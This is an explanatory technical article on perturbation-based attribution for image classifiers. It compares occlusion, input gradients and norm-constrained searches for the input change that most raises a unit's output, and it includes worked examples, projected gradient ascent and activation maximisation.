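# Perturbation-based attribution: searching for the input change that most raises a unit's output, and when the gradient is enough

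## What does it mean to explain a unit by changing its input?

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain what a neural network computes by changing its input and measuring how a number inside the network, or at its output, responds. If covering a dog's face makes an image classifier stop reporting a dog, the face mattered to that classification. One version of the method uses optimisation to find the small change to the photograph that most raises the "dog" score, then infers from that change which parts of the photograph matter. This search has to run the network many times. Calculating the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel takes only one forward and one backward pass, and under some conditions it can replace the search.

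### The network as a function

A neural network is a function whose input is a vector x, a list of numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the list holds a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, 150,528 numbers in all. The network computes many more numbers from these, layer by layer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked with an eight-layer image classifier whose first layer turns such a photograph into 96 grids of 55 by 55 values, about 290,000 numbers. Its last layer gives one score for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

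A unit here is any scalar that the network computes from its input, and f(x) is its value. It can be the activation (the output value) of one neuron, the score of a class, or a weighted sum of many neurons. Some evidence supports this broad definition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. The two kinds of collection were equally coherent. In a network trained on handwritten digits, for example, the images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and the images for one random combination shared a loop at the lower left.

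A forward pass is the calculation from input to output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, sums them, and applies a nonlinear step, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without nonlinear steps, the network would be a single linear function. A backward pass starts at a chosen unit and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. This single pass computes the input gradient, ∇f(x), which consists of 150,528 partial derivatives, one for each input coordinate.

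Classifiers need one more piece of vocabulary. The raw score that the network gives to a class is a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits S into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The difference between logit and probability matters when explaining one class. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of 0.67. If the second logit falls from 1 to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.84, although its own logit has not changed. An optimiser can therefore raise the probability of "goose" by lowering the logits of the other bird classes. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised logits when they generated images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They also tried maximising probabilities, but the resulting images were less striking.

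### Attribution and saliency maps

An attribution gives each input coordinate a number for its importance to a chosen unit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a vector of contributions R₁, …, R_N, one for each of the N input features. Arranging these contributions in the shape of the image and colouring them by value gives a heatmap. A saliency map is an attribution with one importance value per coordinate or region. If a pixel has three colour values, their importance values have to be merged to give one per pixel; Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three derivatives.

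"Contribution" can be defined in different ways, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, a second input, such as a black image, that represents the feature's absence. They reason that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would happen without that cause. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods developed since then and conclude that all of them depend on such choices. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

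Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, tested attribution methods with real users and found that they helped people spot a bias in simple settings but did little to help them understand a model in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them is important. A change found by search provides some of that missing information, because it specifies how each pixel should change, but people may not be able to interpret it.

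### One photograph, three questions

Much of the disagreement between methods arises because people ask different questions but call all of the answers "importance". We can distinguish three of these questions using one of Zeiler and Fergus's test photographs, of a Pomeranian (a small, fluffy dog) and a tennis ball.

What happens if this patch is removed? Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the photograph and recorded the probability of "pomeranian" at every position. This is occlusion. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible the network's top label became "tennis ball". The importance of a patch p is then a plain difference:

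$$R_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced by grey})$$

Whether covering a region raises or lowers the output is informative. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper about another kind of heatmap, includes occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" in which covering some regions lowers the score and covering others raises it, possibly because those other regions contain evidence for a competing class. The result also depends on which unit is measured. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, the strongest grid of activations in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

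Occlusion has the advantage of measuring a real effect on the real network, but the result depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues got maps that concentrated on the main subject only with the larger patches, and *Grad-CAM* reports trying six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels before settling on 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. A grey square over part of a dog also makes an unnatural image, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall simply because the training data contained no images like it. The method is also slow, because a 35-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel image in 36,100 positions and each position needs a forward pass.

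The input gradient measures how fast the output changes with each pixel value. If the derivative for the red value of some pixel on the dog's nose is 0.02, then raising that value by a tiny amount h raises the unit's output by about 0.02h. This rate applies at this exact photograph, and it can be very different from the effect of removing the pixel. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that will be worth C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. An investor holds 100,000 dollars of the first and 1,000 of the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But removing the first would reduce the final capital more, because it accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and the second for only 10,000.

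The search looks for the allowed change to the input that raises the output most, where a limit defines which changes are allowed. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, a 2025 paper on neural networks as models of the brain, uses a typical limit. It raises or lowers a single model output while changing no colour value by more than 3/255 of its range. For the Pomeranian, the result would be another array of 150,528 numbers, positive where a brighter value helps the "pomeranian" logit and negative where a darker one does. Because all the pixels change together, the search can use combinations of changes that have an effect only when made together. For example, the function f = x₁x₂ has zero gradient at (0, 0), and changing either input alone does nothing, but raising both by 0.1 increases the output to 0.01.

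A one-neuron example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how easily the three questions get confused. Their function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output to 0, so occlusion gives x an importance of 1, while the gradient at x = 2 is zero. They count this against the gradient, and it does fail as a measure of what x contributed. But the gradient is right as a guide to raising the output, because 1 is the function's maximum and no search could find a higher value.

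### Measuring the size of a change

Without a limit, the search could replace the Pomeranian with an entirely different picture. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ, the difference between the new input and the old. Size can be measured in several ways, called norms, and each permits a different kind of change. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formulas for the four in common use.

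The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²), and limits the total energy of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest single |δᵢ|, so it caps every colour value separately. L1 adds up the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|. L0 counts how many values change and ignores by how much. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, because doubling a change ought to double its size and here the count stays the same.)

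Two changes to the same photograph can be very different. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, one change might shift every value by 3/255, which is hard to notice, while another might raise 20 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

| Norm | What it limits | All 150,528 values move by 3/255 | 20 values move from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values change | 150,528 | 20 |
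| L1 | the summed change | 1,771 | 20 |
| L2 | the total energy | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| L-infinity | the change to any one value | 0.012 | 1 |

The scattered bright dots and the faint shift are practically the same size in the L2 norm. The dots are 85 times larger in L-infinity, and the shift is almost 90 times larger in L1. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that L2 can stay small when many pixels change slightly, and that an L-infinity limit restricts how much each pixel changes but not how many change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses L0, L2 and L-infinity because most earlier work did, and says that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

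The choice of norm also determines which change the search finds. Suppose the investor now has a budget of 1,000. Under L1, the two changes together can total at most 1,000 dollars, so all of it goes into the second investment and the final capital grows by 10,000. Under L-infinity, each holding can grow by 1,000, so both do, and the gain is 11,050. Under L2, the best plan puts about 994 dollars into the second and 104 into the first, for a gain of roughly 10,055. An L0 budget of one would allow a change to only one holding but wouldn't limit its size, so L0 needs a second limit, such as the range of values a pixel can take. Although the investor's model and starting point are the same throughout, a heatmap of these changes would show one important input under L1 and two equally important ones under L-infinity.

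### Where the idea came from

Researchers began using the gradient and the search to explain individual predictions within a few years of each other. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of a class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single data point in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. In one test, they applied it to a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. For almost all non-steroids containing an epoxide, a reactive ring of three atoms, the gradient indicated that more epoxide would raise the predicted risk. For almost all steroids, it was slightly negative, which agrees with what chemists already knew about steroids being immune to the epoxide's effect.

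Also in 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues searched for the image that most activates a given unit by repeatedly following the gradient uphill. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied both approaches to large image classifiers. They searched for an image to represent each class, and computed saliency maps for individual photographs, each with a single backward pass. That same year Szegedy and colleagues, including Erhan, used an optimiser to find barely visible changes that make a network misclassify a picture, and called the results adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and used this idea to derive a fast way of making adversarial examples.

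Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanation vector, scaled to length one, comes from a search over all input changes of length one for the change that most raises the probability of a different class. The gradient solves this problem exactly if the probability rises in a straight line over the whole distance. It fails in another case they described, where a data point sits in the middle of a cluster with another class on its left and on its right. The gradient there is zero, even though a move in either direction would eventually change the classification. A modern network's output bends like this in a great many places, and a search that follows the bends needs many passes through the network, while the gradient needs only one. When does the gradient give the same answer as the search?

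## How is the search for the best input change set up and solved?

To compare the gradient with the search, we first need an exact statement of the search problem. Given an input x, a unit f and a perturbation budget ε, the task is

$$\max_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The solution is a change δ*, whose entries indicate the importance of the corresponding inputs. Attacks on classifiers solve the same kind of problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) searches an L-infinity ball around an image for the change δ that raises the classifier's loss the most.

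### Budget or penalty

Another version of the problem has no hard limit and charges for size instead:

$$\max_{\delta}\; f(x+\delta) - \lambda\|\delta\|^2$$

A high λ penalises large changes heavily, so it corresponds to a small budget. Suppose the best penalised change has size 0.5. No other change of size 0.5 or less can give a higher output, because its penalty would be no larger and it would therefore score higher on the penalised objective than the best change. The best penalised change therefore also solves the budgeted problem with ε = 0.5. If f is linear and its gradient has an L2 length of G, the best penalised change has size G/(2λ), and doubling λ halves it. The same λ thus gives a photograph with a steeper gradient a larger budget, which matters when comparing heatmaps across photographs.

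A budget ε may have no matching penalty weight λ. For example, if f(x) = x³, the starting input is x = 0, and inputs must stay between 0 and 1, then the best change under a budget of 0.5 is δ = 0.5. But no λ gives that answer, because the penalized objective δ³ − λδ² is highest at δ = 1 when λ is below 1, at δ = 0 when λ is above 1, and at both when λ equals 1.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give up exact control over the budget because the penalised problem can be much easier to solve. They assume that the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Any λ above L/2 then makes the penalised objective strongly concave, so it has a single peak and simple gradient ascent converges to it quickly. However, a large λ permits only small changes. ReLU networks also don't meet the condition,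 because their gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

### Why the search can miss the best change

Following the gradient uphill always leads to the best answer if the function is concave, shaped like a single hill. With just two ReLU neurons, this search can fail. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(x) is a valley with its bottom at zero and a steeper slope on the right. At x = −0.1 the gradient is −1, so if x can change by at most 0.5, the search moves left and ends at −0.6, where the output is 0.6. The best allowed input is 0.4, where the output is 1.2, but the output would have to fall before rising to that value.

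An exact method exists for ReLU networks because they compute a single linear function on each linear region, a set of inputs that turn the same neurons on and off. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The method lists all the regions, finds the best point in each by linear programming, and keeps the point with the highest output. It works for any budget with flat sides, such as an L-infinity ball. But a single hidden layer of 300 neurons can divide a photograph's input space into 2³⁰⁰ regions, about 10⁹⁰. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method can do essentially better in the worst case. Even approximating the maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve many problems that have no known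 fast method.

Their proof encodes such a problem in a network. An example is picking one person from each of three teams so that all three know each other. The network has three inputs, each encoding a choice from one team, and its output is a sum of narrow spikes for valid choices and for pairs who know each other. The maximum is 6 if a suitable trio exists and at most 5 if it doesn't. Between the spikes the output is flat, so the gradient there gives no direction to follow. The search can be hard even with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers ReLU networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Deciding whether the size of such a network's output stays below a threshold is coNP-complete, so a fast method for this problem would also give one for every problem in NP.

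Trained networks seem easier to search than these worst cases. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, taken from sets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together, with no outliers. But the changes that produced them were far apart, typically at angles of about 90 degrees to each other. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist, but say that gradient-based methods would struggle to find them. An attacker can use any of these changes, but the differences between them are a problem for attribution. The search gives a dependable estimate of how far the output can rise, but the heatmap may depend on where the search started.

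### Choosing what to maximise

The choice of f affects what the answer means. The table below uses the same three classes, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and its last four columns show how three possible changes affect the first class. The loss for that class is the cross-entropy, −log P, which is low when the class's probability P is high. The margin is its logit minus the second class's.

| Effect of the input change | Logits | Logit | Probability | Loss | Margin |
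|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1 |
| All logits rise by 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Second logit falls by 2 | 2, −1, 0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Third logit falls by 3 | 2, 1, −3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1 |

A search on the logit would pick the first of these changes, which does nothing for the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalize this objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all probabilities and losses unchanged, but it can change the logits' gradients in any way. If that function were five times the brightness of the top left pixel, a search on the "pomeranian" logit would brighten that pixel, even though the added function doesn't affect which class wins. A margin avoids the problem because the added function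 cancels in the subtraction, but it answers a narrower question, such as what separates a Pomeranian from a tennis ball for this network.

Probabilities avoid it too, but they mix evidence for a class with evidence against its rivals. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares heatmaps for the three top-scoring classes of a photograph. Similar classes, such as related dog breeds, have similar maps when the target is the logit but rather different ones when it is the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also describes cases where the two targets lead to radically different conclusions. Probabilities also flatten out near 1. When the probability is 0.999, raising the class's logit by 0.1 adds only about 0.0001.

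Researchers who want to show what a unit responds to have drawn opposite conclusions from this. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) recommend optimising the softmax, or its logarithm, for images that are specific to one unit, because an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) prefer the logit, for the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues. The logit is the better target for finding everything that counts as evidence for a hartebeest, and the probability is better for finding what distinguishes it from the other classes.

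Maximising the loss reverses the aim, because it looks for the change that would do the most damage to the current classification. For the first class in the table, the gradient of the loss is

$$-0.33\,\nabla S_1 + 0.24\,\nabla S_2 + 0.09\,\nabla S_3$$

The search therefore removes evidence for the first class and adds evidence for the others, giving more weight to the second class because it is already the stronger alternative. A pixel can be important here because changing it would make the dog look more like something else.

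For a neuron inside the network, the search can maximize either the neuron's output or its total input before the nonlinear step. When a ReLU neuron is off, its output and gradient are both zero, so the search has no starting direction. Its total input usually still has a nonzero gradient.

### Projected gradient ascent

The usual way to solve the budgeted problem is projected gradient ascent. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) sets out the general recipe for Lp norms, the family that includes L2 and L-infinity. For those two norms it goes as follows:

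1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random δ inside the budget.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at x + δ to get the gradient g at that point.
3. Take a step of size η. Under L2, add η·g/‖g‖. Under L-infinity, add η·sign(g), which moves every value by η, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project δ back into the budget. Under L2, if δ is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖. Under L-infinity, cut every entry above ε down to ε and raise every entry below −ε to −ε.
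5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel has a valid value, for example between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep the δ with the highest output.

With ε = 0.25, the L2 projection shrinks the change (0.3, 0.4) to (0.15, 0.2) and keeps its direction, while the L-infinity projection gives (0.25, 0.25), which points in a different direction. The original pixels were valid, so clipping to the valid range can only shrink entries of δ and can't break the budget. But *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) warns that clipping can interfere with the optimiser. For instance, an optimiser with momentum may keep pushing up a pixel already at maximum brightness. The penalised version needs no projection onto a ball. Its gradient is ∇f(x + δ) − 2λδ, and the second term pulls the change towards zero more strongly as the change grows.

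The result of the search depends on where it starts. For f = x₁x₂ at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, a search that starts with δ = 0 never moves. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04, a search that starts at (0.02, 0.05) goes to (0.06, 0.09) and then to (0.10, 0.13), which is projected back to (0.10, 0.10). The output there is 0.01. A search that starts at (−0.02, −0.05) ends at (−0.10, −0.10) with the same output. The two answers are equally good but point in opposite directions, which is a small example of what Mądry and colleagues saw.

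Random restarts repeat the whole search from new points and keep the best result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), whose method looks for the smallest change that alters the label, reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially on networks trained to resist attack. Some searches run for a fixed number of steps, and others stop when the output reaches a target or hardly rises any more. Long runs may add little. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) finds only a marginal difference in accuracy under attack between 100 and 1,000 steps, and restarts add little there too. Its network has a defence against such attacks, so results on an ordinary network may not level off in the same way.

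Passes through the network take up nearly all of the search's running time, so we can estimate that time by counting them. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass. A search with 100 steps and ten restarts therefore takes 1,000 of each, plus a forward pass at the end of each run to measure its final output. The input gradient takes only one of each. Restarts don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but the steps within a run must run one after another.

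### Limiting how many pixels change

A search under L2 or L-infinity usually changes nearly every pixel a little, which makes for a noisy heatmap. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, add a limit on the number of changed values. They define the group-feature importance function, where ℓ is the loss of the classifier on an image x with label y:

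$$I^{k,\rho}(x,y) = \max_{\tilde{x}}\; \ell(\tilde{x},y) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|_0 \le k,\;\; \|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 \le \rho$$

The change may alter at most k values and have an L2 norm of at most ρ. If x̃* is the solution, the heatmap shows |x̃* − x|. With k = 1 the search considers each value separately, while a larger k lets it find groups of values that matter together even if none matters much alone. The map uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a pixel became brighter or darker. Because the target is the loss, the map marks where a change would hurt the classification most.

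The limit on k makes the problem combinatorial. A photograph with 150,528 values contains about 11 billion pairs of values and about 10⁴⁵ groups of ten, and in principle each group needs its own search. The search also can't move gradually from one group to another, because the L0 count jumps by one as soon as the change to a value becomes nonzero.

Singla and colleagues replace the count with an L1 penalty, a standard move in statistics, and turn the L2 limit into a penalty as well. They also replace the network's loss with an approximation built from its derivatives at x, either a linear one or one that includes curvature. The definition thus concerns the real network, but the maps come from a simpler function. In the linear case, with g now the gradient of the loss, the problem becomes

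$$\max_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta - \lambda_1\|\delta\|_1 - \lambda_2\|\delta\|_2^2$$

The L1 term can hold an entry at exactly zero because it penalizes each unit of change by λ₁, however small the entry. The squared penalty is negligible near zero, so on its own it lets every entry with a non-zero gradient move a little. Suppose three pixels have gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, with λ₂ = 1. Without the L1 penalty, the best change is (0.25, 0.15, 0.025). With λ₁ = 0.1, it is (0.2, 0.1, 0), because changing the third pixel would raise the output by only 0.05 per unit, less than the L1 penalty of 0.1 per unit.

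Ordinary gradient steps handle this badly, because the slope of the L1 penalty flips sign at zero and entries tend to hop back and forth across it. Singla and colleagues saw poor convergence and switched to proximal gradient steps. Each one first takes a normal step of size α on the smooth part of the objective, everything except the L1 term, which gives a vector v. It then applies soft thresholding to every entry:

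$$\delta_i = \operatorname{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i| - \alpha\lambda_1,\, 0)$$

Any entry of size αλ₁ or less becomes exactly zero, and the others move towards zero by αλ₁. In the example, a first step from zero with α = 0.5 gives v = (0.25, 0.15, 0.025). Applying the threshold αλ₁ = 0.05 gives (0.2, 0.1, 0), which is already the best change. On photographs, Singla and colleagues use ten iterations of an accelerated version called FISTA.

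The map's sparsity depends on λ₁. They start with λ₁ at 0.00001 and multiply it by ten until the whole change is zero. Then they choose the map with the highest loss among those in which at least three quarters of the pixels are zero. If no map qualifies, they try smaller steps in λ₁.

The L1 version doesn't fully reproduce the L0 one. In the example, a limit of k = 2 would select the same two pixels but change them in the ratio 5 to 3, while the L1 penalty changes them in the ratio 2 to 1. Singla and colleagues prove that the replacement is tight under a condition on the curvature of the loss, but they admit this condition is difficult to check for a deep network. They compare the maps by eye, since they regard measuring the quality of a saliency map as an open problem. Their maps have less scattered noise and follow the main object more closely than plain gradient maps.

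### Activation maximisation asks about the unit alone

The same uphill steps can also produce an image from nothing. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this as activation maximisation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} f(x)$$

The limit applies to the size (norm) of the whole image rather than to its distance from a given one. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and after every step rescaled the image to the average norm of those in the dataset. They tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern with nearly the same activation. They worked with small networks and images of at most 28 by 28 pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used the penalised form for their class images. They started from a blank image and maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², which also penalises the norm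 of the image I itself.

Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps per image on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the "ladybug" logit, all four produced red and black spotted patterns, and the smallest network, MobileNet, filled its image with several ladybirds. These images describe what the unit responds to, but they don't explain its response to a particular photograph. If the network labels a picture of a red car "ladybug", the preferred image is still the same, so it doesn't show which part of the car was responsible. A search near the photograph can, because its result depends on the starting image and on what a small change to that image can do. A large enough budget removes this dependence. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 1 allows every possible image, so the best answer is the same for the car as for the Pomeranian.

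## How does a single gradient replace the search?

The search needs many passes because the gradient changes as the input moves, so every step has to begin with a new one. If the unit's output rose and fell in straight lines, a single gradient would describe it everywhere. The shortcut treats the network as if this were true near x and replaces it with a linear approximation:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = \nabla f(x)$$

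Here g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Since f(x) doesn't depend on δ, the task is now to make g·δ as large as possible with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The original problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but this one can be solved exactly in a line of algebra.

### The best change under each norm

Under L2, g·δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and has the maximum allowed length, ε. The best change is therefore εg/‖g‖₂, and it raises the output by ε‖g‖₂.

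Under an L-infinity limit, each coordinate can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The best perturbation moves each one by the full ε, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative, so δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). Each coordinate contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total gain is ε‖g‖₁.

Under an L1 constraint, the absolute changes to all coordinates can sum to at most ε, and each unit of change to coordinate i can raise the output by |gᵢ|. Changing only the coordinate with the largest absolute derivative therefore gives the largest gain, ε‖g‖∞. If two coordinates tie for the largest, any split of the change between them is equally good.

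In each case the gain is ε times a norm of the gradient, known as the dual of the norm that limits the change:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} g\cdot\delta$$

The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a limit of ε on the Lp norm allows a gain of ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

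Take a unit with three inputs, a gradient of g = (3, −4, 0) and a budget of ε = 0.1.

| Norm | Best change | Contribution of each input | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 0.18, 0.32, 0 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.7 |
| L1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.4 |

The three changes are different even though they come from the same gradient. (Under L-infinity the third input could also move anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, because its derivative is zero and moving it has no effect on the linear approximation.)

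L-infinity has the highest gain here only because the same ε allows larger changes under it than under L1 or L2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest matching the budgets by the typical change per coordinate, which for d coordinates means multiplying the L-infinity budget by d^(1/p) to get the Lp budget. With three inputs, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 then corresponds to 0.17 under L2 and 0.3 under L1. The gains become 0.7 for L-infinity, 0.87 for L2 and 1.2 for L1, which reverses the order. L1 now has the highest gain because it can put all of its larger budget into the most effective input.

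In a photograph, many tiny effects can add up. Suppose each of the 150,528 colour values has a derivative of 0.001 or −0.001, and each may change by 3/255. Moving every value in the direction its derivative favours gives a linear gain of 1.77, whereas moving them in random directions typically changes the output by only about 0.005, because most of the effects cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method applies the L-infinity solution to the loss to make adversarial examples quickly.

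### The gradient map as a Taylor expansion

Simonyan and colleagues reached the gradient map by a different route. They began with a linear classifier, which gives an image I the score

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

In this classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance for class c. A deep network has no such fixed weights because its score is a highly non-linear function of the image. Simonyan and colleagues therefore approximated the score around a given photograph with the linear function above (its first-order Taylor expansion) and used the slope as the weights. Their saliency map shows the absolute values of these weights.

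They also interpreted the map in a way closer to the search, with the size of the derivative indicating which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. In the three-input example, raising the output by 0.1 takes a change of 0.025 in the second input alone or 0.033 in the first alone, and can't be done by changing only the third.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They treated the top 5% of pixels in each map as part of the object and the bottom 30% as background, and used colour to classify the rest. The resulting boxes had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on images with marked object positions. Their network was trained only on class labels, yet its gradients contain some information about where objects are. But the test doesn't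 measure how accurately the linear approximation predicts the effect of changing those pixels.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) still uses the gradient of the logit as its basic map and credits it to Baehrens et al. and Simonyan et al.

### A choice of norm inside every gradient map

A gradient map normally shows |gᵢ| for each coordinate. Under L2, it also shows the relative sizes of the changes that make up the best linear change, because each |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|. Under L-infinity, every coordinate with a nonzero derivative moves by the same amount, so a heatmap of the change would be almost uniform. We have to read importance from each coordinate's contribution to the gain instead, which is ε|gᵢ| and so is also proportional to the value on the gradient map.

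A gradient map doesn't show the contributions under L2, which are proportional to gᵢ². In the example, the first two inputs contribute 0.18 and 0.32, a ratio of 9 to 16, although their derivatives have a ratio of 3 to 4. A heatmap for L1 would have a single bright dot. Anyone who presents a gradient map as the change that would raise the output most has therefore chosen a norm, even if they don't mention it.

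Merging the three colour values of a pixel involves another choice of norm. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative, while the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later method, SmoothGrad, that adds the absolute derivatives up. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, work out the dual for groups of coordinates. If each group may change by an L2 distance of at most ε, its contribution is ε times the L2 length of its part of the gradient. The same reasoning applies to the three colours of a pixel, and the limit on how they may change determines how to merge them:

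| Limit on the change within a pixel | Importance of the pixel | Derivatives (3, −4, 0) | Derivatives (4.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: the three colours share a total of ε | Largest absolute derivative | 4 | 4.5 |
| L2: the colour moves a distance of at most ε | Length of the derivative vector | 5 | 4.5 |
| L-infinity: each colour may move by ε | Sum of absolute derivatives | 7 | 4.5 |

The second pixel is the more important one under the rule of Simonyan and colleagues, and the less important one under the other two.

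The map's appearance also depends on how it is scaled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes scaling it by the 99th percentile of its values and clipping everything above that. Without clipping, a few extreme pixels can leave the rest nearly black, so the map looks much like the L1 answer.

### Penalties give scaled or thresholded gradients

The linear approximation also solves the penalised problem. With a squared L2 penalty, the objective is g·δ − λ₂‖δ‖₂², and setting its derivative to zero gives

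$$\delta = \frac{g}{2\lambda_2}$$

This is again a multiple of the gradient. With λ₂ = 25, the example gives (0.06, −0.08, 0), exactly the L2 solution for a budget of 0.1. (Singla and colleagues print the factor as 1/λ₂, but a constant factor makes no difference to the heatmap.)

Adding an L1 penalty, as Singla and colleagues do, gives a soft-thresholded gradient:

$$\delta_i = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\max(|g_i|-\lambda_1,\,0)}{2\lambda_2}$$

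With λ₁ = 1, the change in the example shrinks to (0.04, −0.06, 0). With λ₁ = 3.5, only the second input changes, by −0.01, and with λ₁ = 4 or higher, no input changes. The formula gives the answer directly, so the linear version doesn't need the iterations of FISTA.

Singla and colleagues introduced their method to capture groups of pixels that matter together, but the linear version can't do this because a linear function has no interactions between pixels. Once λ₁ is fixed, each entry of the linear solution depends only on that pixel's own derivative. The same is true if we keep the hard limit of k changed values. Under the linear approximation, the best group of ten is the ten values with the largest absolute derivatives, so a computer can sort the values instead of searching through 10⁴⁵ groups. Interactions therefore can't explain why the linear version's maps look less noisy than gradient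 maps clipped to the same sparsity. If both maps start from the same gradient and keep the same number of values, they keep the same ones, and soft thresholding only makes the weaker ones fainter.

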